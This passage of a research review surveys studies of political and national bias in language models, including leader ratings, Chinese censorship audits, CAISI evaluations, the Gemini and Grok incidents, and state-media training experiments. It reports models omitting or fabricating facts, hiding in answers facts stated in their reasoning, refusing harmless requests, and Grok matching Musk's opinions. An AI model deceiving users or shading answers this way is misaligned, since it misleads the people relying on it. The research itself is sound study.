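Each model's neutral text is halfway between its own arguments, so the two models have the same neutral point, even though the second model's neutral text is 20 points more favourable to immigration. The neutral-point method can't detect a developer or a language that shifts all three kinds of text together, so the five-to-one ratio doesn't measure the overall influence of either. Buyl and colleagues' method could detect such a developer, because it compares what different models write about the same people.

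The two studies also covered different models and subjects. Amayuelas and colleagues tested no Russian or Arab models, and their two Chinese models, Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, both have many users abroad. Their topics were general, such as healthcare and education, and didn't include the Chinese or Russian government. A developer's country might matter much more when a model describes a Hong Kong activist than when it writes about public transport. Buyl and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could divide up the variation in their ratings in the same way and compare the two studies more directly.

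### Democratic and authoritarian leaders

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested how five American models, two Chinese and one French rate political leaders in English and Mandarin. This part of the study was a forced-choice survey. The researchers asked each model 39 questions about the current leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether it approved of the leader's handling of the economy, with answers on a four-point scale. They averaged the answers into a score from –1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and used a standard classification of political systems to sort the leaders into democratic and authoritarian. The table shows how much higher democratic leaders scored than authoritarian ones.

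| Model | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.15 |

In English, the Chinese models preferred democratic leaders at least as strongly as most of the American ones. Switching to Mandarin weakened this preference in six of the eight models, including the American models GPT-4o, Llama and Claude. Claude and Grok refused to answer so many questions that their figures are less informative.

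Part of the change in Mandarin was a general rise in approval. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English, but six also rated democratic leaders higher. Buyl and colleagues found more positive answers in Chinese too. A higher score for an autocrat is therefore not in itself evidence of sympathy for autocracy, and the narrower gap between ratings of authoritarian and democratic leaders is better evidence. On a separate questionnaire of 30 statements about obedience, punishment and strong leadership, every model also agreed more in Mandarin, although the difference was statistically significant for only four.

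The researchers also asked models an open question, "Who is a role model?", for 222 nationalities. In English, 38.0% of the people named were political figures, and another model classified 35.9% of those as authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45.3% and 42.0%. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that models often take "role model" to mean a historically important person. Adding a definition that stressed benefit to others reduced the number of authoritarian figures named but did not eliminate them.

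### How models explain the Middle East

A text can be fair to every politician it mentions and still explain a region in a one-sided way. In *Computational Orientalism*, Shahid (2026) looked for such one-sided explanations in English conversations with GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B-Instruct, a small model from Abu Dhabi. The study draws on literary scholar Edward Said's argument that Western writing treats the Middle East as a passive, uniform place that outsiders must interpret.

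Shahid turned this argument into seven scales from 0 (the pattern is absent) to 3 (it organises the whole answer). One measures whether people in the region appear as actors or only as people things happen to. Another measures whether the answer treats Western concepts as plain analysis but local ones as needing special justification. Each model had 140 conversations of four exchanges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them all.

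GPT-4 averaged 1.73 across the seven scales and Falcon 2.18. The largest difference was in how much agency the answers attributed to people in the region. Both models scored high on the use of Western concepts, at 2.49 and 2.58. Shahid also found that GPT-4 often acknowledged the region's diversity but then generalised about "Middle Eastern societies". She calls this "Said-washing" and found it in 87.9% of GPT-4's conversations and 62.9% of Falcon's.

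Building a model in the Gulf did not make its answers less Orientalist in this comparison. The results can't show that it made them more Orientalist, because Falcon, with 7 billion parameters, is much smaller than GPT-4, and smaller models tend to write less nuanced text. Shahid proposes repeating the test with a Western model of Falcon's size. No independent human raters checked Claude's scores. Shahid also didn't score similar conversations about another region, such as Latin America, so the high scores for Western concepts may reflect how these models write about politics anywhere.

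### Neutrality and even-handedness

Buyl and colleagues argue that no neutral standpoint exists from which to call one model biased and another unbiased. They cite the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who wants democracies to let opposing views compete openly instead of suppressing their differences. De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because a model that presents several viewpoints still has to choose what to emphasise. Disagreement between models doesn't prove this, since models could disagree even if a neutral standpoint existed. The argument depends on the claim that people from different cultures mean different things by "neutral", and no measurement can settle which of them is right.

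The researchers therefore oppose laws that require neutral models, because whoever defines neutrality could use the definition to restrict speech and information. They would rather see developers disclose their design choices and governments prevent a few companies from dominating the market. De Bie compares this with the press, which democracies keep free without expecting every newspaper to be neutral.

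A narrower standard avoids some of these difficulties. In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, a judge compares a model's responses to matching requests from opposite sides and decides whether both got the same kind of help, so nobody has to say where the centre is. Amayuelas and colleagues applied the test to 12,318 pairs of their argued passages, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. The unevenness was worst on gender, immigration and climate change. Uneven help favoured the supporting side 11.5 times as often as the opposing side. A typical uneven answer listed the arguments the user had asked for and then rebutted them one by one.

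Developers differed much more on this test than on the neutral point. Mistral's two models were even-handed in 97.1% and 98.8% of pairs, and Cohere's two in 78.0% and 69.2%. These figures depend on which model judges the pairs. On a smaller set, Gemini rated 85.9% of pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini rated 97.2% even-handed, largely because GPT-5.4 mini accepted answers that undermined the arguments they presented. People have not yet graded the pairs independently.

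Even-handedness also depends on which requests the evaluator treats as opposites. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, warns that zero on such a scale may not be the ideological centre, because one side's statements may be more specific or persuasive. Someone also has to decide that both sides deserve equal help. To do well on this test, a model must argue equally well for and against democracy, a standard that many supporters of democracy would reject.

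Gemini was among the most progressive models in Buyl and colleagues' study, while Gemini 3 Flash was even-handed in 99.6% of pairs in the later study. Google may have changed the model in the intervening year, or the two methods may measure different things, since a model could argue both sides equally well and still favor one side when it describes a politician. Researchers could find out by using both methods on the same version of Gemini.

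## Refusals, omissions and developer edits in deployed chatbots

A model can lean one way on average without anyone at the company intending it. A deliberate choice is more likely when a chatbot refuses to discuss an imprisoned writer or suddenly starts pushing a political claim. Researchers have looked for such choices by auditing released models, and two American companies have described choices they made themselves.

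### 145 questions about Chinese politics

The most detailed audit of refusals is Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. Pan and Xu put 145 questions to four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 2). DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025, and the other seven from 2023.

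Every question asked the model to introduce a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Each model answered the list in random order in 100 separate conversations, except Ernie Bot, for which the researchers obtained fewer conversations.

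In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that were "completely inaccurate", meaning that they left out the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she is a journalist who was arrested. Such answers took three forms:

- Refutation disputes the question. One Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist.
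- Avoidance leaves out the main point. A question about internet censorship brought the reply that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, with no mention of the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.
- Fabrication replaces the facts with invented ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

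Inaccuracy is weaker evidence than refusals. DeepSeek's inaccuracy rate was about 22%, but BaiChuan's and ChatGLM's were about 8%, within the GPT models' range of 6–10%. A model that refuses most questions may also have fewer chances to be wrong, and some of the errors could be the ordinary mistakes models often make about little-known people.

Chinese models also gave shorter answers, but refusals explain part of the difference. Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 400 characters, close to GPT-4's average and longer than Llama 2's, according to Pan and Xu's supporting information.

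### Other explanations for the gap

Training text may be part of the reason Chinese models refuse more often than American ones, since censors have already removed a good deal from the Chinese web. If it were the whole reason, the gap should mostly disappear when the questions are asked in English. Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English with every model except Ernie Bot. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

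Chinese models might also refuse more often because they are less capable, or more cautious about everything. To check, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China may discuss or that have a well-known official account, including Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these questions far less often, and the gap with non-Chinese models narrowed. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and rarely refused questions about leaders or historical events.

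This second check doesn't fully rule out the influence of training text. The researchers chose the 30 subjects by their own judgement and then confirmed that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. The less sensitive subjects are therefore also the ones that Chinese websites cover best.

ChatGLM refused least, possibly because it came out before China's rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023. But it is a single model, and its academic origins could also explain the difference.

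Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor in the refusals, but warn that their study does not establish that it causes them. They observed finished models at particular times and could not compare the same company with and without the rules.

### Website filters and trained behaviour

A chatbot's website can block an answer that the model itself would give. Pan and Xu sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), which may behave differently from the consumer apps. When they tried the apps by hand, some questions ended the whole conversation. Ernie Bot would suggest a change of subject and then erase the exchange. Such a filter is part of the company's service, so people who download the model do not get it.

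Running downloaded weights on one's own computer is the simplest way to exclude such filters. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek R1 and found that the model still refused or gave official answers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three comparison models, two from OpenAI and one from Meta, did not flag as harmful. They needed the comparison because an existing collection of supposedly censored questions contained many plainly dangerous requests, and one of the OpenAI models refused 83% of them.

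R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on the censored prompts. It gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the other 2.7%. The researchers kept only the prompts that R1 censored, so these figures show the form of the censorship but not how often it occurs.

Behaviour in the weights could still come from either pretraining or post-training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers trained the base model to reproduce the chat model's internal activity on harmless text. The two models' activity then matched on other subjects but diverged on politically sensitive questions about China. The same procedure with Llama 2 produced no such divergence. This suggests that the behaviour comes from Qwen's post-training,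 although the comparison can't show whether Alibaba intended it.

A model may also leave out facts it has learned. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, cites a 2025 paper in which Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found that DeepSeek's final answers omitted or reworded sensitive facts that appeared in its written reasoning. Gaps in the training text can't explain those cases.

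### The US government's evaluations

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did.

The underlying percentages were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models. CAISI also has a stake in the outcome, since it belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

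In December 2025, CAISI reported that answers from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with those from September.

Neither CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro nor its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a political test. CAISI ran downloaded weights of both models on its own servers and warns that the developers' APIs could give different results. In August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department about the lack of political tests. Khanna (2026) points out that the administration told CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study Chinese models for censorship and to publish the results "as appropriate".

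### From refusal to official framing

Newer Chinese models refuse less, so a test that counts only refusals would show less censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, followed three generations of small Qwen models. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the score for steering the reader towards the Chinese Communist Party's account rose to its maximum. The test had only 32 English questions and 16 Chinese ones, and a single AI judge scored the steering. In a related check, AI judges found two to three times as much political evasion as human raters did.

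A much larger study, *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the same trend. It tested nine open-weight models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. The images covered subjects such as Tibet, Taiwan and the 1989 protests, and some questions used text alone. Two AI judges scored 21,708 responses for refusal and, separately, for official framing, such as calling detention facilities in Xinjiang "vocational training centers". Three human experts checked a sample of 200.

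Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell and official framing rose. Chinese models used official framing 1.6 or 3.2 times as much as the others, depending on the judge. Prompting in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, and this happened in every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. However, all nine models were small. The Qwen generations also differed in size and design, so the trend across them may not come from a change of policy at Alibaba.

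Chinese testing standards could encourage this shift. CEIAS reports that a provider must submit 2,000 test questions before public release. The model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, by refusing or by answering within official limits, but may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A model that recites the official account can meet both requirements, while one that refuses anything near a sensitive subject may fail the second requirement. None of these studies tested whether the standards had this effect.

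The official account can also turn up in answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. In April 2026, CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 began with Australia but soon moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows how often the models wrote about China instead of the country they were asked about on the ten most sensitive topics.

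| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Most of CEIAS's questions were about other countries' affairs, so Qwen's low figures don't necessarily contradict Frank's result. On questions about Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately, Qwen failed 97.5% of the time. Even a question about Taiwanese cuisine produced a statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

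CEIAS ran each question once in each language, and Claude scored the answers. It sent the requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them to various hosting companies. Some hosts may add their own system prompts or use altered versions of a model, so the figures can't be attributed to the models' weights alone.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the most recent large comparison, found more mixed results. The study, published by the testing company Vals AI in October, put hundreds of open questions to Chinese, American and other models. Among recent Chinese models, only DeepSeek's latest refused often. The others tended to endorse official positions instead, but not always. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited the United Nations, journalists and researchers.

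Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, but the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. This suggests that both shared training text and the developer play a role. Ozerov counts an answer as favourable if it looks positive from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so the scores depend on that point of view.

*Guided Intelligence*, by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that versions of DeepSeek that developers had modified to stop refusals still gave answers that followed official guidance. The study, funded by a Swedish government agency, found some official guidance in models from all ten companies it tested. It was qualitative, so it can't show how common such answers are.

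### Google's images of people

American developers also make adjustments that affect how their models portray people. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot began to generate images, and users soon found that it drew German soldiers from 1943 as Black and Asian people. It also declined some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

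Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the failure in a company blog post the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may want to see more than one ethnicity. But the tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong, such as historical scenes. Raghavan said the model had separately become far more cautious than Google intended and had refused some harmless requests.

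The post confirms that Google deliberately sought variety and says the historical errors were unintended. It does not say whether "tuning" meant further training or an automatic addition to users' requests. Google began to allow images of people again in August 2024, with a new image model and at first only for some paying users.

### xAI's changes to Grok

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, provides clearer evidence about system prompts. On 14 May 2025, it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on Musk's social network X. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to review such changes more strictly and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

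Outsiders could therefore see some of the next edits. In early July, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in replies on X, and xAI removed the second instruction.

Many observers blamed that instruction, but xAI gave a different explanation when it apologised on 12 July. xAI said an update to other code behind the X account, active for 16 hours, had introduced unwanted instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist posts, and the underlying language model was not at fault. Outsiders could not confirm this explanation from the published prompt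 alone.

Days later, xAI also reported that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model sometimes searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI to match them. xAI responded by instructing it to base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

These edits can't explain why Grok favoured people associated with national sovereignty in Buyl and colleagues' study, because the answers date from late 2024, before the edits were made. If the researchers used the model without a system prompt, an earlier prompt can't explain it either, and training is the likelier source.

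### What a developer can change overnight

The system prompt is part of the text that a model continues in every conversation, so adding or removing a sentence there affects the next reply to every user. Training text influences answers only through the model's parameters, so to change its effect, a developer has to train the model further, test the result and replace the old version. A single new document among trillions of tokens would also make little difference.

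Ozerov's test shows that a little text in a system prompt can change a model's answers. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the prompt stated that they were working inside a company in mainland China than when it named the United States. The prompt only activated a tendency the models already had from training, without asking for any particular opinion.

| Where the developer intervenes | Typical time needed | How outsiders can look for it | What usually stays hidden |
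|---|---|---|---|
| Filter around the model | Hours | Compare the website with a downloaded copy | The list of blocked terms |
| System prompt | Hours | Read published prompts, or compare the app with the API | Unpublished instructions |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Compare the base model with the chat model | The rating instructions and their purpose |
| Pretraining text | Months | Inspect the text, if the developer publishes it | Most of the text behind the leading models |

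With a closed model, outsiders can ask the same questions every week and notice when the answers change, but they often can't tell whether the company edited the prompt, added a filter or replaced the model. They can detect refusals automatically, but to find omissions they need to know beforehand what a full answer would contain, so Pan and Xu had to specify the key facts for each question.

A company that trains an open-weight model further may weaken the lean it inherits. Ozerov found that some adapted versions of Qwen were less favourable to China, though the original lean could still reappear. Training a separate model on another model's answers may pass on less of the lean. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the American company CTGT trained a model this way on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that the new model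 did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship on 152 pairs of test questions. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it designed the new one for financial reasoning, so the copied answers may have contained little about politics.

Even a clear pattern in a model's answers doesn't show what caused it. Ozerov found that OpenAI's latest image model sometimes inserts official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Chinese law gives a Chinese developer a reason to train a model to do this, but OpenAI has no such legal duty. Its model may have picked up the wording from its training data.

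## Training experiments that test where national bias comes from

Even a large audit of finished models can't show which stage of training caused a bias. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 19,712 responses about tensions between the United States and China. The developer's country, the prompting language and the issue mattered about equally, and every model leaned further towards China when prompted in Mandarin. But the effect of the developer's country combines everything that Chinese and American developers did differently.

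Researchers can narrow down the cause of national bias by isolating one stage of training. They can train copies of one starting model on different texts, or compare a developer's base model with its chat model. The second method is cheaper, but the researchers don't control how the developer turned the base model into the chat model, and usually know little about it.

### State media in the training text

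*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, July 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace national bias to training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues ran six studies, five of them about China.

China's Communist Party scripts some news articles and directs newspapers to publish them. The researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles from earlier work that probably followed such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine, and called the combined set state-coordinated media.

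The researchers searched for text matching state-coordinated articles in CulturaX, an open collection of cleaned web text from Common Crawl that includes about 189 million Chinese documents. A program compared the five-word sequences in each document with those in the articles, and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 as a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs, and each judged that at least 85% of those just above this threshold involved copying, either from one text to the other or from a common source.

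About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that name political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The share was close to the average for documents about football and the weather. The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1.

A developer could not remove most of this text by blocking official websites, because only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. State outlets often leave their articles free to read, while some independent newspapers charge readers and are suing AI companies to keep their work out of training data. A matched page may not be entirely propaganda, however, since many combine several pieces of content and some share only standard official phrases with the scripted articles.

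OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested five of the companies' models for memorised phrases. They chose the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguish state-coordinated media from the rest of CulturaX, and gave each model the first ten words of each. The models came close to the real ending for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, depending on the model, which was at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

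To check whether official slogans were simply easy to guess, the researchers looked at how the opening words of each phrase continue elsewhere in CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones. The official phrases should therefore have been harder to guess, which makes it more likely that the models had seen them in training.

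### Adding state media to a model's training

Finding the text in a model's training data doesn't show that it changes the model's answers. To test this, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents:

- Scripted news articles.
- Other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
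- General web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, without any that resembled state-coordinated media.

The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000. They then trained every version, including one with no extra Chinese text, to answer questions, using the same 6,706 examples, most of them in English. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the version with no extra Chinese text.

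After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but had smaller effects. The other newspaper articles covered similar subjects in the same years, so the scripting probably explains the difference between the copies of the model trained on the two kinds of article. The general web pages are a weaker comparison because their authors also wrote under censorship.

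Here are the answers of the four versions to two of the questions, after 64,000 documents where there was extra text:

| Extra training text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | To a certain extent |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy | Yes, and the government severely punishes misconduct |
| Other state-controlled news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but candidates need government approval |
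| General web pages | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, in a multi-party system |

The answers differ starkly on autocracy but less on elections, where the most critical answer came from the copy trained on ordinary state-controlled news. No single answer is good evidence of how the training text affected the model.

The 80% figure also measures how often answers became more favourable to the government, not by how much. A copy whose answers were always very slightly more favourable would score 100%. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own instead of against another, scripted news still produced the largest increase in favourable answers.

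The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text. It was nearly as strong in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. English answers also became more favourable, but less so. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, so the extra text had not just made the model more positive about every government. The researchers repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B and reached the same conclusions.

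The 6,400 documents contributed at most 512 tokens each, or 3.3 million in total, compared with trillions in ordinary pretraining. The experiment doesn't show that a government could shift a commercial model with a few thousand articles, though. Text has more influence when it comes late in training, and the scripted articles came at the very end of pretraining. In a real training run, they would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese that the new text had little to compete with.

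The researchers also translated the 6,706 question-answering examples used in post-training into Chinese and repeated the experiment. The extra pretraining text had a smaller effect for all three sets of documents, although only the language of the examples had changed. Even post-training that isn't aimed at politics can therefore weaken what a model picked up in pretraining.

### The same question in Chinese and English

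If state media affects commercial models in the same way, those models should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions, where chance would give 50%.

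With a model as the judge, the figure for questions about China rose from 72.6% for GPT-3.5 to 84.0% for GPT-4o, and from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The more capable models were therefore no less affected. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

The researchers wrote those questions themselves, so they repeated the test with questions that people had asked elsewhere. They took 822 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The commercial models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. But the researchers estimate that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat open with a request about Chinese politics, and nearly half of these ask for help writing a text, such as a school essay.

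### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extended the comparison beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Sweden. This rule excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic because no single government controls most of what people write in them. The researchers asked two GPT models and two Claude models about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a yearly rating by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

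The less free a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. In the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little between the two languages, or the one in the national language was more critical. The pattern mostly held when the researchers compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English. It generally did not hold when they asked about the United States or China in the 37 languages, so models don't simply give more favourable answers about every government in the languages of less free countries.

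*Nature* took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by then the companies had essentially retired the models it studied. In a Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers report that they repeated their analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and that the findings held.

Only the Llama experiment shows that state-coordinated text changes a model's answers, and it used small models under artificial conditions. The comparisons between Chinese and English show that the prompting language affects the answers, but not that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese might be more favourable to their government for other reasons. The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from Sweden in many other ways, including how much text in their languages is online. A model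 with little Turkmen text may rely more on whatever official pages it has. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that only the influence of state media fits all six. Their argument is persuasive for China and more tentative for the other countries. They have no evidence that any government influenced the models deliberately.

### Seven models before and after post-training

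Two months before the *Nature* paper appeared in print, Bladon and Bent (2026) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They tested seven pairs of open-weight base and chat models from three Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI).

The researchers wrote 79 short accounts of incidents between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The researchers filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries and asked models which country had acted more justifiably. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, swapped the order of the names, and switched which country was the aggressor. The main results use the 31 incidents in which models usually named one country as more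 justified and the other as less justified, as a real preference would produce.

They did not count the answers. Instead, they read the probabilities that the model assigned to "A" and "B" as its next token and expressed them as log-odds:

log-odds = ln(probability of siding with China ÷ probability of siding with the other country)

Zero means no preference, and positive numbers favour China. To turn log-odds back into a probability, use the formula that reward models use to predict raters' choices:

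probability of siding with China = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−log-odds)

In English, the base model of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored –0.15 in log-odds, or about a 46% probability of siding with China. The chat model scored +2.91, or about 95%. Bladon and Bent describe this as an 18-fold shift in odds, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds, so the shift would be 18-fold only if the base model had started at even odds. It started at 0.86 to 1, so the shift is 3.06 in log-odds, or about 21-fold.

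The table shows the English results for all four Chinese developers, converted the same way. For the last column, the chat models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 46% | 95% | 70% |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | 44% | 54% | 41% |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | 19% | 48% | 8% |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | 38% | 33% | 41% |

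Post-training made three of the four Chinese models more favourable to China and all three Western models less favourable to it. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as having shifted towards the developer's country or region. A Western model counts if it became less favourable to China, even if it did not begin to favour its own country. Mistral's chat model favoured France only when the prompt was in French.

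Six out of seven is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because seven coin tosses would come out at least this lopsided one time in eight. A test that accounts for the size of each shift gives a clearer result (p = 0.032), but two of the six shifts are hard to interpret. Mistral's base model gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its preference between them means little. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that Zhipu may already have trained it on some post-training material.

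Only Qwen ended up clearly favourable to China. Its preference weakened but remained when the researchers told it to answer as neutrally as possible. The preference also extended to invented countries, with the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong scoring highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. But when Qwen could reason first, the preference shrank, and its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country. A user who asks Qwen to explain itself might therefore notice little of the preference.

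Bladon and Bent can't tell whether post-training gave the models these preferences or made existing ones measurable. A base model may have absorbed a view of China that a multiple-choice test doesn't bring out. But Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on "A" and "B", so misunderstanding the format probably doesn't explain its result. The earlier comparison of Qwen's internal activity on political questions also pointed to post-training.

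Bladon and Bent excluded incidents involving Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Hong Kong because their method needs incidents in which either country could take either role. These are the topics where a Chinese developer has the strongest legal reasons to intervene. All the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) shows that post-training can change several things at once, and not always in the same direction. The study compared nine models from two families, which began with the base models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. For most of the models, the researchers could separate supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, from the later training on preferences.

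One experiment tested dialects using transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word to another. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to guess the word. The base models were right about 5–8% of the time in every dialect. After one version of supervised fine-tuning, Mistral's accuracy rose by 29.3 percentage points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 17.1.

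Every group gained from post-training, but Americans gained most. Part of that gap may already have existed in the base model but stayed hidden, because the base model almost always failed and so couldn't fail much more often for one group than another.

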